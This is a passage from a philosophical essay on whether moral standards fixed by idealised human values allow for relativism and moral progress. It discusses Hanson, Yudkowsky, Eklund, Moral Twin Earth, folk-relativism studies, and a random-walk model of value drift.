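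Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same argument would apply to our biological descendants. Selection and training will change them as well, so by this reasoning they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He thinks that if we reject that conclusion about our great-grandchildren, we should doubt the premises. Joy may be common, we may be able to infer something about later wants from past selection, and we may go on influencing our descendants' behaviour for a long time instead of having one chance at the start.

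Hanson's criticism doesn't apply to the numbered argument at the start of this section, which says only that change doesn't by itself make values better, not that it makes them worse. Hanson is criticizing the further claim, which Yudkowsky defended in 2009, that human value is fragile, so that if our descendants lost even one essential part of it, their future could be worth almost nothing. Someone who accepts the fixed standard but rejects fragility has no reason to expect the worst of her descendants.

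Yudkowsky accepts both, so he needs to explain why human descendants are safer. (Carlsmith's argument that "us" might shrink to one person raises the same problem for him in a different way.) Hanson considers two explanations. The first is that machines may change faster, but he replies that culture changes quickly too and that he doesn't see why calendar time should matter. The second is that human desires are less pliable, but he thinks culture makes us quite pliable. One reader of the 2012 comment offered a third explanation, that although generations of humans disagree about which god to worship or whether they may kill their enemies, these differences are small within the range of possible minds. That seems right about the past, but it is less reassuring about descendants who can redesign themselves.

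Two readers of the 2025 post disagreed about how unpredictable wants are. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was predictable, since a crude detector for nourishing food will respond to anything similar enough. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning works poorly for peacocks' tails, and worse for poetry, chess and monasticism. If Grunewald is right, we can't say much in advance about what distant descendants will want. But some of the unpredictable results were good, at least by our current values, which weakens the inference from "unpredictable" to "worthless".

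### The exchange with Katja Grace

Hanson discussed this with Katja Grace in a recorded conversation. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased it in *Tales from the Drift Wars* and warned that his version is not a transcript. Grace suggested that the changes in human values over history mostly concern means, and that core values such as enjoying one's experience have not changed. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

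Hanson also argued that people don't know which of their own values are fundamental. For example, we can't tell whether we want profits so that others will like us, or the reverse. Someone who loves a song might not mind if it disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as there was music, or if music gave way to some other skilled and expressive art. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

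Grace answered by imagining a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew. She was fairly sure that this world lacked what she cared about, even though she wasn't sure what that was. Her answer makes sense on the fixed-standard view, because a person can recognise a clear failure without knowing how general her values are. The Pebblesorters, for example, could see that a heap of 91 was wrong centuries before anyone could say what made heaps correct. But in the case of the song, if our idealised values don't settle whether people must have music or only something like it, the standard is indefinite, and a future with the new art instead of music might be neither better nor worse.

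Grace also asked why we shouldn't at least try to reduce the risk of losing what we value. Hanson said this was neither feasible nor fair. He argued that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us to exist, and that we should let our descendants choose what to become, as we do. He added that it would have been a mistake for engineers in 1960 to decide what all future computers could be like. Grace replied that those engineers did build the computers they wanted at the time.

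The appeal to fairness has weight, but it relies on our own values rather than on a neutral point outside them. Yudkowsky lists both fairness and control over one's own life under "right". A defender of the fixed standard can therefore agree that our descendants should have a large say in their own values and still think they could choose badly.

Carlsmith considers a related argument that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek, and so we shouldn't make our descendants more like us. He replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered, but that would give us no reason to approve.

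Carlsmith asks instead whether the *Greeks* would be glad, after reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind if someone had explained why no one is by nature another person's property. If so, preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own idealised values. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes this optimistic view of most people from the past. Hanson answers that they would miss, among other things, worship of their gods, respect for elders and loyalty to the family line. He also thinks that argument has done little to change values, and that people mostly go along as the world changes around them.

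This answer creates a problem for Hanson. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should be as permissive as they were, then we should accept a future that would horrify us even after full reflection. Carlsmith questions why that would be good. He doesn't conclude that we should seize control, since he shares some of Hanson's unease about doing so. But he says we can guard against a horrifying future without freezing our present opinions or brainwashing anyone. For example, if a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it to a button that will create someone else, you haven't tampered with either person's mind.

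Hanson gives Grace a reason for letting the future be strange. If we keep our descendants' values close to ours, he says, civilisation will stay in one solar system and decay. If we let them change, they may fill a million galaxies and have another trillion years of experience among other civilisations. He chooses the second future, although its inhabitants will have very different values from ours. He may be right, but he is assuming that growth and a great deal of experience are worth having, which is a judgement about what is good, not about who will win.

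## Is this relativism, and is it parochial?

Chappell objected that, on Yudkowsky's view, people with different fundamental values would use "right" for another standard and so wouldn't contradict us. Suppose the people of the year 3000 have such values and call despising mercy right. If we spell their word "ryght", then despising mercy is ryght but not right, and each side can truthfully call the other wrong in its own language. This looks like relativism to many critics. *Moral Kombat*, a paper on moral disagreement, describes some of them as arguing that the result is absurd and that any theory implying it should be rejected.

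The charge applies only to people whose word has come to refer to something different from ours. If the people of the year 3000 despise mercy but inherited our word with its reference unchanged, or would stop despising mercy after enough reflection, they are simply mistaken.

### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known version of the criticism comes from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same there as at home, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ, and nobody would say that the two planets disagree about water.

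Moral Twin Earth is also nearly a copy of our planet. Its people use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions, much as we do, but different natural properties lead them to apply these words. Suppose that good consequences regulate our use of "right", while something like Kant's rules about how to treat persons regulates theirs. If killing one innocent person would save five, we say that the killing is right and they say that it isn't.

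Dowell's *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014) quotes the theory that Horgan and Timmons were attacking, which holds that each moral term rigidly designates the one natural property that causally regulates how human beings use it. Horgan and Timmons argue that if this were true, we would react as we do to the water case and say that people on the two planets mean different things. They think it is far more natural to say that people on both planets mean the same by "right" and differ in their moral beliefs. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post on the argument, concludes that it is probably a mistake to model moral words on words like "water".

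The fixed standard implies that speakers on the two planets could fail to contradict each other. A defender can point out that the theory under attack is cruder than hers, because it ties "right" to whatever causes people to use the word now, while she ties it to idealised values, on which the two planets might agree after enough reflection. But we can stipulate that they wouldn't. Eklund (2012) makes the same point in *Alternative Normative Concepts* about Frank Jackson's theory that moral words refer to whatever fits our "mature" moral beliefs. Two communities can have different mature moralities if "mature" only means freed of incoherence and the like, and the theory is trivial if it means correct.

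### A conflict of aims

Yudkowsky accepts that people can be at odds without disagreeing about any fact, because they want different things. Two shipwrecked men may agree that a lifeboat has one seat left and that they both need it, and still fight over it. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if humans and Pebblesorters went to war for the galaxy, it would be odd to say they agreed completely. It is odd, but they would agree only about what is right and what is prime, and would still be fighting over what to do with the galaxy.

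The lifeboat example doesn't explain why we would want to give the people of the year 3000 reasons for mercy and would expect them to answer, since the two men in the lifeboat have nothing to argue about. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who calls meek and gentle people good, on an island where people praise those who collect many scalps. He thought the missionary and the islanders were clearly contradicting each other, and concluded that they mean the same by "good", because both use it to commend. This restores the disagreement, but a defender of the fixed standard can't accept Hare's account, on which the main function of "good" is not to name a property.

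Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell Hare's story (while rejecting its stereotypes) and argue that his inference is mistaken. People often disagree while meaning different things by a word. Suppose two councillors argue about whether chess is a sport. Both know how people play chess, but one uses "sport" for any contest of skill and the other only for physical contests. If the council has money for sports clubs, they really disagree about how to use the word, even if neither says so. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

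We and the people of the year 3000 might be having a dispute of this kind about which standard should guide how children are raised. That would explain why both sides offer reasons. But the question in dispute contains the word "should", and they presumably have their own version of that word too. Plunkett and Sundell recognise that basic terms such as "ought" may need separate treatment, and they answer this objection.

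Other philosophers question the thought experiment itself. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who advise us to accept that the people on the two planets don't disagree, even if our intuition is that they do. According to Eklund, David Merli complains that Horgan and Timmons don't explain how the words on Moral Twin Earth came to refer to other properties, and that our reaction might change if they did. I may be confident that the Twin Earthlings mean what I mean by "right" only because I picture people I could persuade.

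Dowell doubts that our reaction is evidence of anything. In Putnam's case, we use our own word "water" to describe a strange liquid, which competent speakers of English might well be good at. In Moral Twin Earth, we have to judge whether a word in an invented language means the same as one of ours. Children learn about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many after hearing them once, and they learn moral words early. It is hard to believe that this gives them the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language. We wouldn't expect someone who can use "elm" to know which words in every possible language mean the same thing.

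This argument seems right about the evidence, and it also undercuts the claim by Hare's followers that they explain the intuition better. But it helps only against an objection about meaning. Someone who dislikes the idea that both sides could be speaking the truth will still dislike it after learning that her reaction is poor evidence about what moral words mean.

### What ordinary speakers say

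Horgan and Timmons assume that most of us would see a disagreement in which one side must be wrong. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), ran six studies of a closely related question. In one design, students read about a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. They were asked to imagine that a classmate thought this wrong and another individual thought it permissible, and then to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

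The other judge was an ordinary student in one version, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon in another, and in a third an extraterrestrial who cared nothing for love or friendship and mainly wanted to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. The students gave mostly objectivist answers when both judges came from their own culture. The more remote the other judge was, the less inclined they were to say that somebody had to be wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues suggest that people have no settled commitment to objective moral truth, and that their view depends on how much they consider radically different perspectives.

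The pentagon-lover closely resembles the Pebblesorters, and the students reacted to it roughly as Yudkowsky's account would predict, but a relativist would predict the same reaction. The people of Moral Twin Earth are also much more like us than this extraterrestrial is, so the students might have sided with Horgan and Timmons about them.

The results are also disputed. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) argues that people are objectivists about actions they regard as both harmful and unjust. *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (Bush and Moss, 2020) argues that most participants don't interpret such questions as the researchers intend. A student who says that the extraterrestrial needn't be wrong may mean only that it can't help being what it is.

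In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested the narrower assumption that if two people disagree, at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. They found moral conflicts in which people tend to say that the two speakers disagree but deny that either has to be incorrect. If ordinary speakers use "disagree" this way, a defender of the fixed standard can say that we disagree with the people of the year 3000 without retracting anything she has said about the two words.

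### Relativist, though rigid?

The fixed standard doesn't imply relativism as defined so far, which is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some person's or group's standard. Our claim that despising mercy is wrong is simply true, and someone in the year 3000 who learned our language would have to accept it. Eklund compares a Briton and an American who look at the same plate. One says "that is chips" and the other says "that is not chips". Both are right because they use the word for different foods, but this doesn't make the truth about food relative.

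Many people still feel that this view is relativist in some way. In 2010 Yudkowsky argued about this with several readers on LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded. One of them conceded that "right" was rigid and that changing human beings wouldn't change what is right. But the reader objected that Yudkowsky could have picked countless other computations, and chose this one because he found it in human brains. Creatures with another computation in their brains would choose differently, and no argument could persuade them to care about ours. The reader thought morality was relative because there was no neutral way to persuade such creatures.

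Yudkowsky answered, as he had in 2008, that what humans favour is not part of the reason to save a child. He said that if he thought it was, he would be a relativist and would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to.

So far the disagreement is largely about the word "relativist". Both sides accept that murder would stay wrong even if everyone came to like it, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. The reader calls a theory relativist because it accepts the second claim, whereas Yudkowsky applies the label only to theories that reject the first. Another reader made the same point, noting that Yudkowsky just says "morality" where other relativists speak of the morality that humans in fact have.

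A third, more fundamental objection concerned a story Yudkowsky had written about aliens who eat their young and call it moral. He said that translating their word as "moral" was a mistake, because they were talking about something else. A reader replied that by the same reasoning, we could conclude that Spaniards have no ethics, only a local concern with family duty. A slaveholder could say that he and the abolitionists don't disagree, because "morality" means keeping the races in their proper relation and the abolitionists are discussing another subject. If we can dismiss any opponent this way, the theory is useless for the disputes we care about.

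A defender of this view needs a test for when two people use the same word to refer to different things, and idealised values provide one. If the slaveholder would have changed his mind after learning the facts and hearing the arguments, he and the abolitionists shared a standard and he was wrong by it. Bitter disagreement and differences in how people use the word aren't enough to show that they are referring to different things. So nobody is entitled to say early in an argument that the other side is talking about something else, and we may never know enough to say it about another human being.

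### Which word to follow

Suppose that we do know enough, and that both sides know all the facts about what is right and what is ryght. Eklund asks what could make our word the one to follow. He imagines a community whose words for "good", "right" and "ought" do the same job as ours. They use them to settle what to do, to criticise and to approve, but the words apply to different acts. (He marks their words with an asterisk; "owght" will do here for their "ought".)

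For example, he supposes that our "ought" follows rules against harming the innocent, while their "owght" depends on consequences. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to do it, and they reply that they know this, but that they owght to. We say that what they owght to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree, and add that what one ought to do isn't what one really owght to do. Everything they say is true, and yet as the child dies we may feel that "there is something there that they missed."

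Suppose another community uses "ryght" where we use "right", and applies it to different acts. It is surprisingly hard to say what would make our word better than theirs. If we ask which acts are really right, the answer is trivially the acts our word applies to, and the same is true for them when they ask which acts are really ryght. McPherson, in a review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, explains why we can't treat the other community as players of a nasty game. If they were only following the rules of a game they loved, we could criticise their decision to play. But their word plays the same part in their decisions that "ought" plays in ours, so they can answer each of our criticisms with a matching one.

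Eklund sees two possibilities. The first is that there is a further question about who is getting things right, but no one can state it. We could then know everything about right and wrong and still care about the wrong thing. The second is that there is no further question, and once we know what is right and what is ryght, we know all there is to know. He thinks those who accept the second possibility should attach less importance to what is right. He says it would be complacent to go on as before, because the other community can comfort itself in the same way.

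*Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) argues that any attempt to find a feature that makes one community's word better than the other's faces a dilemma. If the feature is itself normative, such as being the word we ought to use, the other community's word has a matching feature, such as being the word one owght to use. If the feature is descriptive, it seems not to bear on which word is better. In an example from Eklund's earlier paper, one community finds food tasty exactly when it contains enough of a certain chemical, while another community's tastes follow no simple pattern. The first community's word "tasty" picks out a neater property, but that doesn't give its members better taste.

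By Eklund's definition, Yudkowsky is complacent, since he knows that other creatures could follow other words and he cares about children as much as before. His position seems more defensible than the label suggests. Eklund asks what basis there could be for giving greater *objective* significance to what we ought to do. A defender can admit that there is none, if "objective" means by a measure that favours neither community. But this gives her no reason to care less about children, because such a measure was never why their lives mattered to her. She does have to give up the hope of showing the other community that it has overlooked something.

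Justin Clarke-Doane draws a different lesson in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). He argues that knowing normative facts can't settle what to do, and that the only people who escape this problem are those who treat "What ought I to do?" as just the question of what to do. We answer that question by forming an intention, and we have to settle it one way because nobody can both push the child and not push her. This fits well with the idea of a conflict of aims, but less well with the claim that "right" names a standard, because on his view a complete description of that standard would still leave us with the decision.

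### Three meanings of "parochial"

A person is parochial in one sense if she cares only about people like herself. The fixed standard doesn't require this. The people of a town might found a hospital and, out of their own convictions, write into its charter that the doctors must treat any stranger who arrives. The charter would come from the townspeople without favouring them. In the same way, human values can be the source of a standard by which the suffering of arena animals, distant descendants or aliens counts for as much as our own. Whether it does depends on what our idealised values are, and we can't learn that from the theory of meaning.

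"Parochial" can also mean taking one's standard from one's own values, and the view is certainly parochial in this sense. One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that it is empty for him to say humans are better than Pebblesorters, since he had defined "better" by what humans care about. The complaint is mostly fair, because outdoing the Pebblesorters means little when they aren't trying to meet that standard. But humans can still do very badly by it, and this includes us as well as people who keep slaves or enjoy the arena.

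Someone might also call us parochial for refusing to reconsider. This complaint would be justified if "right" named whatever matches our current opinions. But it names what matches our idealised values, which take account of any argument that would persuade us, whoever makes it. If people in the year 3000 told us that we had ignored the pain of some creature we boil alive, and their argument would persuade us once we understood it, then we are already wrong by our own standard. But if an argument could persuade only someone who already despised the weak, we can listen to it and understand why others accept it, but it doesn't affect what is right.

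The last restriction isn't peculiar to this view, since everyone, including the moral realist, has to weigh arguments with some prior sense of which ones are good. But the realist treats her values as evidence about what is right, and evidence can be misleading. A defender of the fixed standard can't say that our idealised values might be entirely wrong, because on her view they fix what "right" refers to. The charge of parochialism still holds to this extent, and avoiding it is realism's main attraction.

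### Better by no one's standard

On the realist view, descendants could be better than us by no one's standard, meaning by a measure that nobody's values set, even after full reflection. Suppose that mercy really is a vice, although no human being of our time would ever be persuaded of it, and that the people of the year 3000 are better for despising it. For this to be true, at least three conditions would have to hold:

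1. There is a truth about mercy that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. "Right" refers to that truth when we use the word, although our idealised values point elsewhere.
3. No rival truth, equally independent of us, has as good a claim to guide what people do.

Some philosophers openly assert the first condition. *The despair of normative realism bot*, an essay on realism of this kind, quotes David Enoch's remark that his theory "wears its ontological commitment on its sleeve". Enoch argues that we can't seriously deliberate without assuming there are facts about what we have reason to do, and that this entitles us to believe in them, much as the role of electrons in explanations entitles us to believe in electrons. The essay expresses suspicion of realists who want such facts without adding anything to the natural world, and predicts that they will end up on one side or the other.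 The evolutionary debunking arguments also make it harder to see how we would know such facts, but they don't show that there are none.

The second condition needs a theory of how the word attaches to the truth. A causal theory may not be enough, because something else might cause us to use "right" as we do. A realist can say that the word's role in guiding action alone determines what it refers to. Then any word with the same role would refer to the same standard, and we would be contradicting the people of the year 3000 after all. This would also vindicate the common reaction to Moral Twin Earth. Eklund finds it mysterious how a role could pick out a property, and suspects that similar problems would arise again with communities whose whole way of evaluating things differed from ours.

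Eklund distinguishes "mere" realists, who believe that there are objective truths about what we ought to do, from "ardent" realists, who also believe that reality itself favours some ways of acting. A mere realist can accept that there are equally objective truths about what we "owght" to do, so she has no better answer than Yudkowsky to a community guided by "owght" instead of "ought". Only ardent realism would provide a better answer, and Eklund doubts that anyone can say clearly what it claims.

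McPherson is more hopeful. In his review, he objects that Eklund dismisses the appeal to genuinely normative properties in a single paragraph and never names an ardent realist. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018), he argues that an ardent realist gains nothing by claiming that a word's job fixes its reference, and can meet Eklund's challenge without that claim. If he is right, the third condition could hold even though other communities have action-guiding words of their own, because those words would pick out something that lacks the authority of what ours pick out. But our words could equally be the ones that pick out something without authority.

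Realism also gives a better answer in the case that was a problem for the rigidified account, where our own world turns out to be G, the world with the gas. A realist can say that human beings are nastier than we had thought. Someone who takes the standard from our idealised values has to say that we were wrong about the arena shows, unless she can find a flaw in how we idealised them.

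## The objection that moral progress becomes impossible, and the reply

A moral realist can say that people have moved closer to a truth that existed before anyone looked for it. Someone who takes the standard from our own values seems unable to claim anything so substantial. Critics argue that if our values are the standard, any future change in them is a loss, and our descendants can do no better than to stay exactly as we are. Any past sequence of changes that ended with us would also look like progress, because we would judge each generation by how nearly it agreed with us. Every generation could then claim moral progress simply by judging the past by its own values.

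The complaint about the future turns out to be easier to answer than the complaint about the past, which has some arithmetic behind it.

### A random path that ends with us

Yudkowsky raised the problem about the past in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), about two weeks before he set out his own theory. He recalls a dialogue he had written between two characters, Obert and Subhan. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that if we measure progress only by the difference from our present state, even a random walk will look like inevitable progress. (A random walk is a path on which each step goes in a random direction.)

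We can check Subhan's claim with a model that Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) uses for a related purpose in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* Suppose a society's morality consists of 26 values, each a number between −1 and +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. In every generation, each value changes by a random amount, independently of the others and with no tendency to go up or down. The variance of these changes (their average squared size) is 0.01, so a typical change is about 0.1.

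The gap between one of today's values and the same value *k* generations ago is the sum of *k* steps. When we square that sum, the products of different steps average out to zero because the steps are independent, and *k* × 0.01 remains. Adding up all 26 values gives

expected squared distance = 26 × 0.01 × *k* = 0.26*k*.

| Generations from today | Expected squared distance from today's values, looking back | The same, looking ahead |
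|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A historian who charted these distances would see that people ten generations ago were far from us, people five generations ago were half as far by this measure, and our parents were very close. She might conclude that humanity had been gradually discovering our values, although nobody in the example was discovering anything. The distances also start growing again after the date of her chart, since the same calculation puts our descendants 2.6 away from us in ten generations. A historian who lived ten generations ago would have placed the turning point in her own time and counted all later change as decline.

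The number of values makes the illusion stronger. With only one, a random path often wanders off and comes back, so the historian would find some remote ancestors who agreed with her. With 26, the wanderings mostly average out. If the steps follow a bell curve, the squared distance ten generations back will lie between about 1.9 and 3.3 in roughly two cases out of three. (The sum can't hold forever, because the values stop at −1 and +1, but steps this small take many generations to get there.)

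Yudkowsky imagines someone extrapolating such a chart and predicting that the future will be even less different from the present than the present is. He also thinks we can't avoid the problem by choosing something that has increased and calling it progress. If we define progress as people helping each other more, the most moral world is one where everyone lives for others all the time, which the computer scientist John McCarthy compared to a procession of ants following each other in a circle. Yudkowsky wants a believer in progress to give evidence of a direction and explain how people who lacked a moral ideal, such as the first democrats, came to have it.

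The same argument came up again in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had recommended making choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Some readers objected that later generations will condemn us, as we condemn people in the past, only because values change at random. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by "progress" he means changes the speaker considers improvements, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just any changes that happen to occur. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think of his choices after more reflection and learning.

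One reader thought this worked for a person but not for a society. Most of us can expect our future selves to have learned something, whereas social norms might change for reasons that have little to do with learning. The reader posted a chart of random walks measured by their distance from the final point, and all of them seemed to converge on it. Norms could also go wrong without being random. Perhaps opinions that sound good and feel good to hold spread more easily now that fewer people live in farming villages, where a mistaken idea could ruin the harvest. Karnofsky answered that he had never claimed today's morals were better overall, and that he had asked what he would think if he had done the things that lead to improvement, not what he will think. By the end they largely agreed. The reader accepted that some past changes were good but still doubted that their causes would reliably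 produce more.

### A test from history

Schwitzgebel has twice proposed that historical evidence could help here. In an earlier post, *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012), he coined the term "Local Pinnacle Illusion" for the mistake of seeing one's own culture as the summit of morality. He suggested choosing twelve issues debated since ancient times, such as democracy versus monarchy, and scoring philosophers' average opinion on each issue in each era.

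He then simulated what the scores might look like. In the random version, each position moved by up to 0.3 in either direction per period, and the most extreme positions appeared as often in the middle of history as at the ends. In the progressive version, he added a steady push of 0.1 towards a target. Many more issues then showed lasting trends, and the extremes tended to come at the beginning and the end. He guessed that a chart starting in the 1600s would look progressive and one starting in antiquity would look random.

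The 2025 version compares whole cultures. Suppose the correct figure for some value is +0.8. If societies tend to improve, those that start near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and those that start at −0.6 should move up over the centuries with some setbacks. If values only drift, no figure should be hard for a society to leave, and a trend in one culture should have an even chance of running the opposite way in another. Schwitzgebel expects trends within a single culture to have some inertia, so comparing cultures is more informative than following one.

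A positive result would be weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Schwitzgebel conceded in 2012 that a lasting trend is at best a necessary condition of progress. One reader pointed out that a government could produce a steady trend by repressing women more and more for two hundred years. Another noted that towns, markets and fast communication have been spreading for centuries and might have changed moral opinion as they spread. In 2025 Schwitzgebel added François Kammerer's suggestion that the dominance of capitalism could produce a lasting historical trend that isn't towards justice.

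In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson argues that if people were learning rationally, their expectations would follow a random walk, because anyone who can foresee that tomorrow's evidence will raise her estimate ought to raise it today. Recent steady trends therefore look to him like something other than learning, and he notes that one of the main ways national values differ correlates closely with national wealth. His reasoning is sound for people who already have all the information in circulation. It is less convincing when an argument spreads slowly from person to person, because an observer can then predict which way average opinion will move even though no individual is ignoring anything she has heard.

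Nobody seems to have run Schwitzgebel's test over the centuries or millennia it requires, so it doesn't yet support either side. The closest study, *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), covers a few decades. It used surveys on 33 moral issues from 94 societies, going back to the 1980s. In 300 random splits of the societies into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at between 0.57 and 0.95. On 25 issues with at least three measurements, earlier and later changes correlated at 0.66. If each society's opinions had wandered independently, both correlations should have been close to zero.

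Their explanation also attempts what Yudkowsky asked for, an account of how moral change gets a direction. They say that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal only to some people, whom they call moral conservatives. Moral liberals therefore shift towards whichever opinion has the best support from harm, fairness and liberty. Conservatives respond equally to both kinds of argument, but as liberals shift, conservatives hear that opinion defended increasingly often, and they follow. Worldwide, the more strongly arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favoured an opinion, the more support it tended to gain, with a correlation of 0.63. The clearest exception was equal rights for immigrants, which lost support even though arguments from fairness support them.

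This is decent evidence that moral opinion has recently moved in a consistent direction. But it covers too short a period to distinguish a lasting tendency from a long swing, and people can be persuaded by bad arguments. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, maintain that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Other records are hard to combine with the surveys. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that norms have loosened since the early 2000s in more than twenty societies. But Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, searched 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 and found that the vocabulary of universal moral concern declined markedly in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Books in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew showed the same pattern.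 Slavery became illegal across most of the world in those two centuries, so word counts may be a poor guide to what people value. Ramezani et al. (2026) have since built a method for reconstructing how the moral standing of particular concepts changed before opinion surveys existed, which is the sort of record the test needs.

### Idealised values as the measure

Even a perfect historical record would show only how values had changed. We need a standard to say whether they improved, and the objection depends on the assumption that our current opinions are the only standard available. On the view under discussion, the standard comes from our idealised values, which may differ from our current opinions.

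On a scale of how much people do for strangers, people at 0 do nothing and people at 14 live like McCarthy's ants, with no time left for friends or anything they enjoy. If our ancestors were at 0, we are at 6, and we would settle on 8 after learning the facts and hearing the arguments, then the standard is 8. We are 2 away from it, and our ancestors were 8 away. Descendants at 8 would have improved on us. Descendants at 14 would be 6 away, which is worse than us but slightly better than our ancestors.

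| What fixes the standard | From ancestors at 0 to us at 6 | From us to descendants at 8 | From us to descendants at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our idealised values (8) | Better | Better | Worse |
| Our current opinions (6) | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Whatever the descendants hold | Better | Better | Better |

The objection that moral progress becomes impossible is correct if our current opinions fix the standard, because we then score perfectly by definition and every change is for the worse. If our descendants' own opinions fix it, they score perfectly instead, and would do so even at −5. In both cases the result is settled before we learn anything about how anyone lives. If idealised values fix the standard, the result is open, and in this example the two groups of descendants score differently for a reason involving strangers and ants.

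The people at 14 could also truthfully tell us that they had continued the trend that took us from 0 to 6, which we were proud of. This is no defence by the fixed standard, because a change that was good for a while can go too far.

Our ancestors could also have been morally better than us in some respects. Perhaps people two centuries ago took better care of elderly relatives than we do, and we would admit this if we thought hard about how our own grandparents spend their days. If our current opinions were the standard, no ancestor could have been morally better than us in any respect, which is hard to believe about any generation.

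Yudkowsky's example of an improvement still to come concerns the moral status of chimpanzees, which he was unsure about in 2008. He could easily imagine a later civilisation that classed chimpanzees as people and blamed us for not freezing those that died in captivity so that they might one day be revived. It would have been difficult for him to choose a question he was sure about, because if I knew that a particular moral belief of mine was mistaken, I would presumably have stopped holding it. But I can be sure that some of my moral beliefs are mistaken without knowing which.

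A person who wonders whether it is wrong to keep a chimpanzee in a laboratory wants to know something that she and her neighbours could all have wrong. Her doubt would make little sense if current opinions were the standard. One of Yudkowsky's readers described how people might discover such a mistake. Suppose they hold that creatures as intelligent as themselves, with equally complex social and emotional lives, deserve equal treatment, and five hundred years later they discover that a group they had excluded meets this description. They change their conduct but keep their principle, and it seems natural to call this progress. Chimpanzees may not meet that description, since another reader thought that language and culture set humans apart. But our principles may contain other conditions that chimpanzees do meet, such as grieving for the dead or suffering from confinement.

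If our idealised values would condemn keeping chimpanzees in laboratories, then the practice is already wrong, and descendants who end it will have done better than we have. If those values would permit it, our descendants may be making a mistake, even if they free the chimpanzees out of kindness.

So the complaint about the future fails. The complaint about the past is harder to answer, because our idealised values start from where we are. If, in the random walk, reflection would move our 26 values by a squared distance of 1, in a direction unrelated to the route by which we arrived at them, then the expected squared distance from the standard is 1 today and was 1 + 2.6 = 3.6 ten generations ago. History still appears to approach the standard, although every step was random. Our ancestors would be worse than us by that standard, but a different random history would have produced a different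 standard, by which other people could have judged themselves better than their ancestors.

The result depends heavily on whether our ancestors shared our standard, that is, whether reflection would have led them to the same place as us. If so, the standard stays fixed while values continue their random walk. We should then expect ten generations of random steps to *add* 2.6 to our ancestors' squared distance from the standard, whatever that distance was, since most directions lead away from any given point. If careful argument persuades us that we are nevertheless closer than they were, we have some reason to doubt that the steps were random.

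### Did slaveholders share our standard?

Many people defended slavery with factual claims, such as that enslaved people were better off than they would be if free, or that they were incapable of governing themselves. These claims were false, and the people who made them had strong motives for not finding out. Others held principles that already condemned slavery. Some of the men who declared that all men are created equal owned slaves, and their critics could point out the inconsistency without appealing to a new principle.

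According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Thomas Nagel thinks the reasons against slavery were always available to anyone who could reason. A slaveholder knew that pain was bad and would have been indignant if another man had claimed absolute power over him. He only had to recognise that the same reasons applied to others. Nagel, a realist, contrasts this with freedom of religion. He thinks nobody in a feudal society could have grasped its justification, because it depends on modern ideas about the individual and the state. Kwame Anthony Appiah adds that many people in Britain believed the slave trade was wrong long before abolition. In his account, a sense of collective shame and honour finally got people to act on that belief. If so, part of what we call a change in values was people starting to act on values they had held for years.

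But some defenders of slavery seem to have wanted racial rank for its own sake. In 1860 William Harris, sent by Mississippi to urge Georgia to secede, said that his state would rather see every white man, woman and child burn on one funeral pyre than live in equality with black people. In a pamphlet that year, John Townsend called a white man's colour a title of nobility in which even the poorest man who owned no slaves could take pride. It is hard to be confident that either man would have changed his mind after learning that black people were his equals in every ability, and learning this might have made him more determined to keep them subordinate.

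Suppose the slaveholders did share our standard. Then their own reflection would have led them to much better views than they held, and abolition was a correction by their standard as well as ours. We can call it progress without simply favoring ourselves, because the slaveholders would have agreed if they had thought the matter through.

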